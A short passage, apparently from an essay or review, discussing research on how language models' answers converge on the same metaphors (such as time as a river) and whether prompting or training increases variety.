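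In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, 132 answers offered several metaphors instead of one, and 26 of the 37 different comparisons appeared only in those answers. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that models can produce unusual ideas when asked for several, but rarely give an unusual one as their only answer. Schaeffer and colleagues also showed that prompting reliably increased measured variety, and they reject *Artificial Hivemind*'s conclusion that the remedy has to come from training. However, a prompt helps only the people who use it, and everyone else will still mostly get the metaphor that time is a river.
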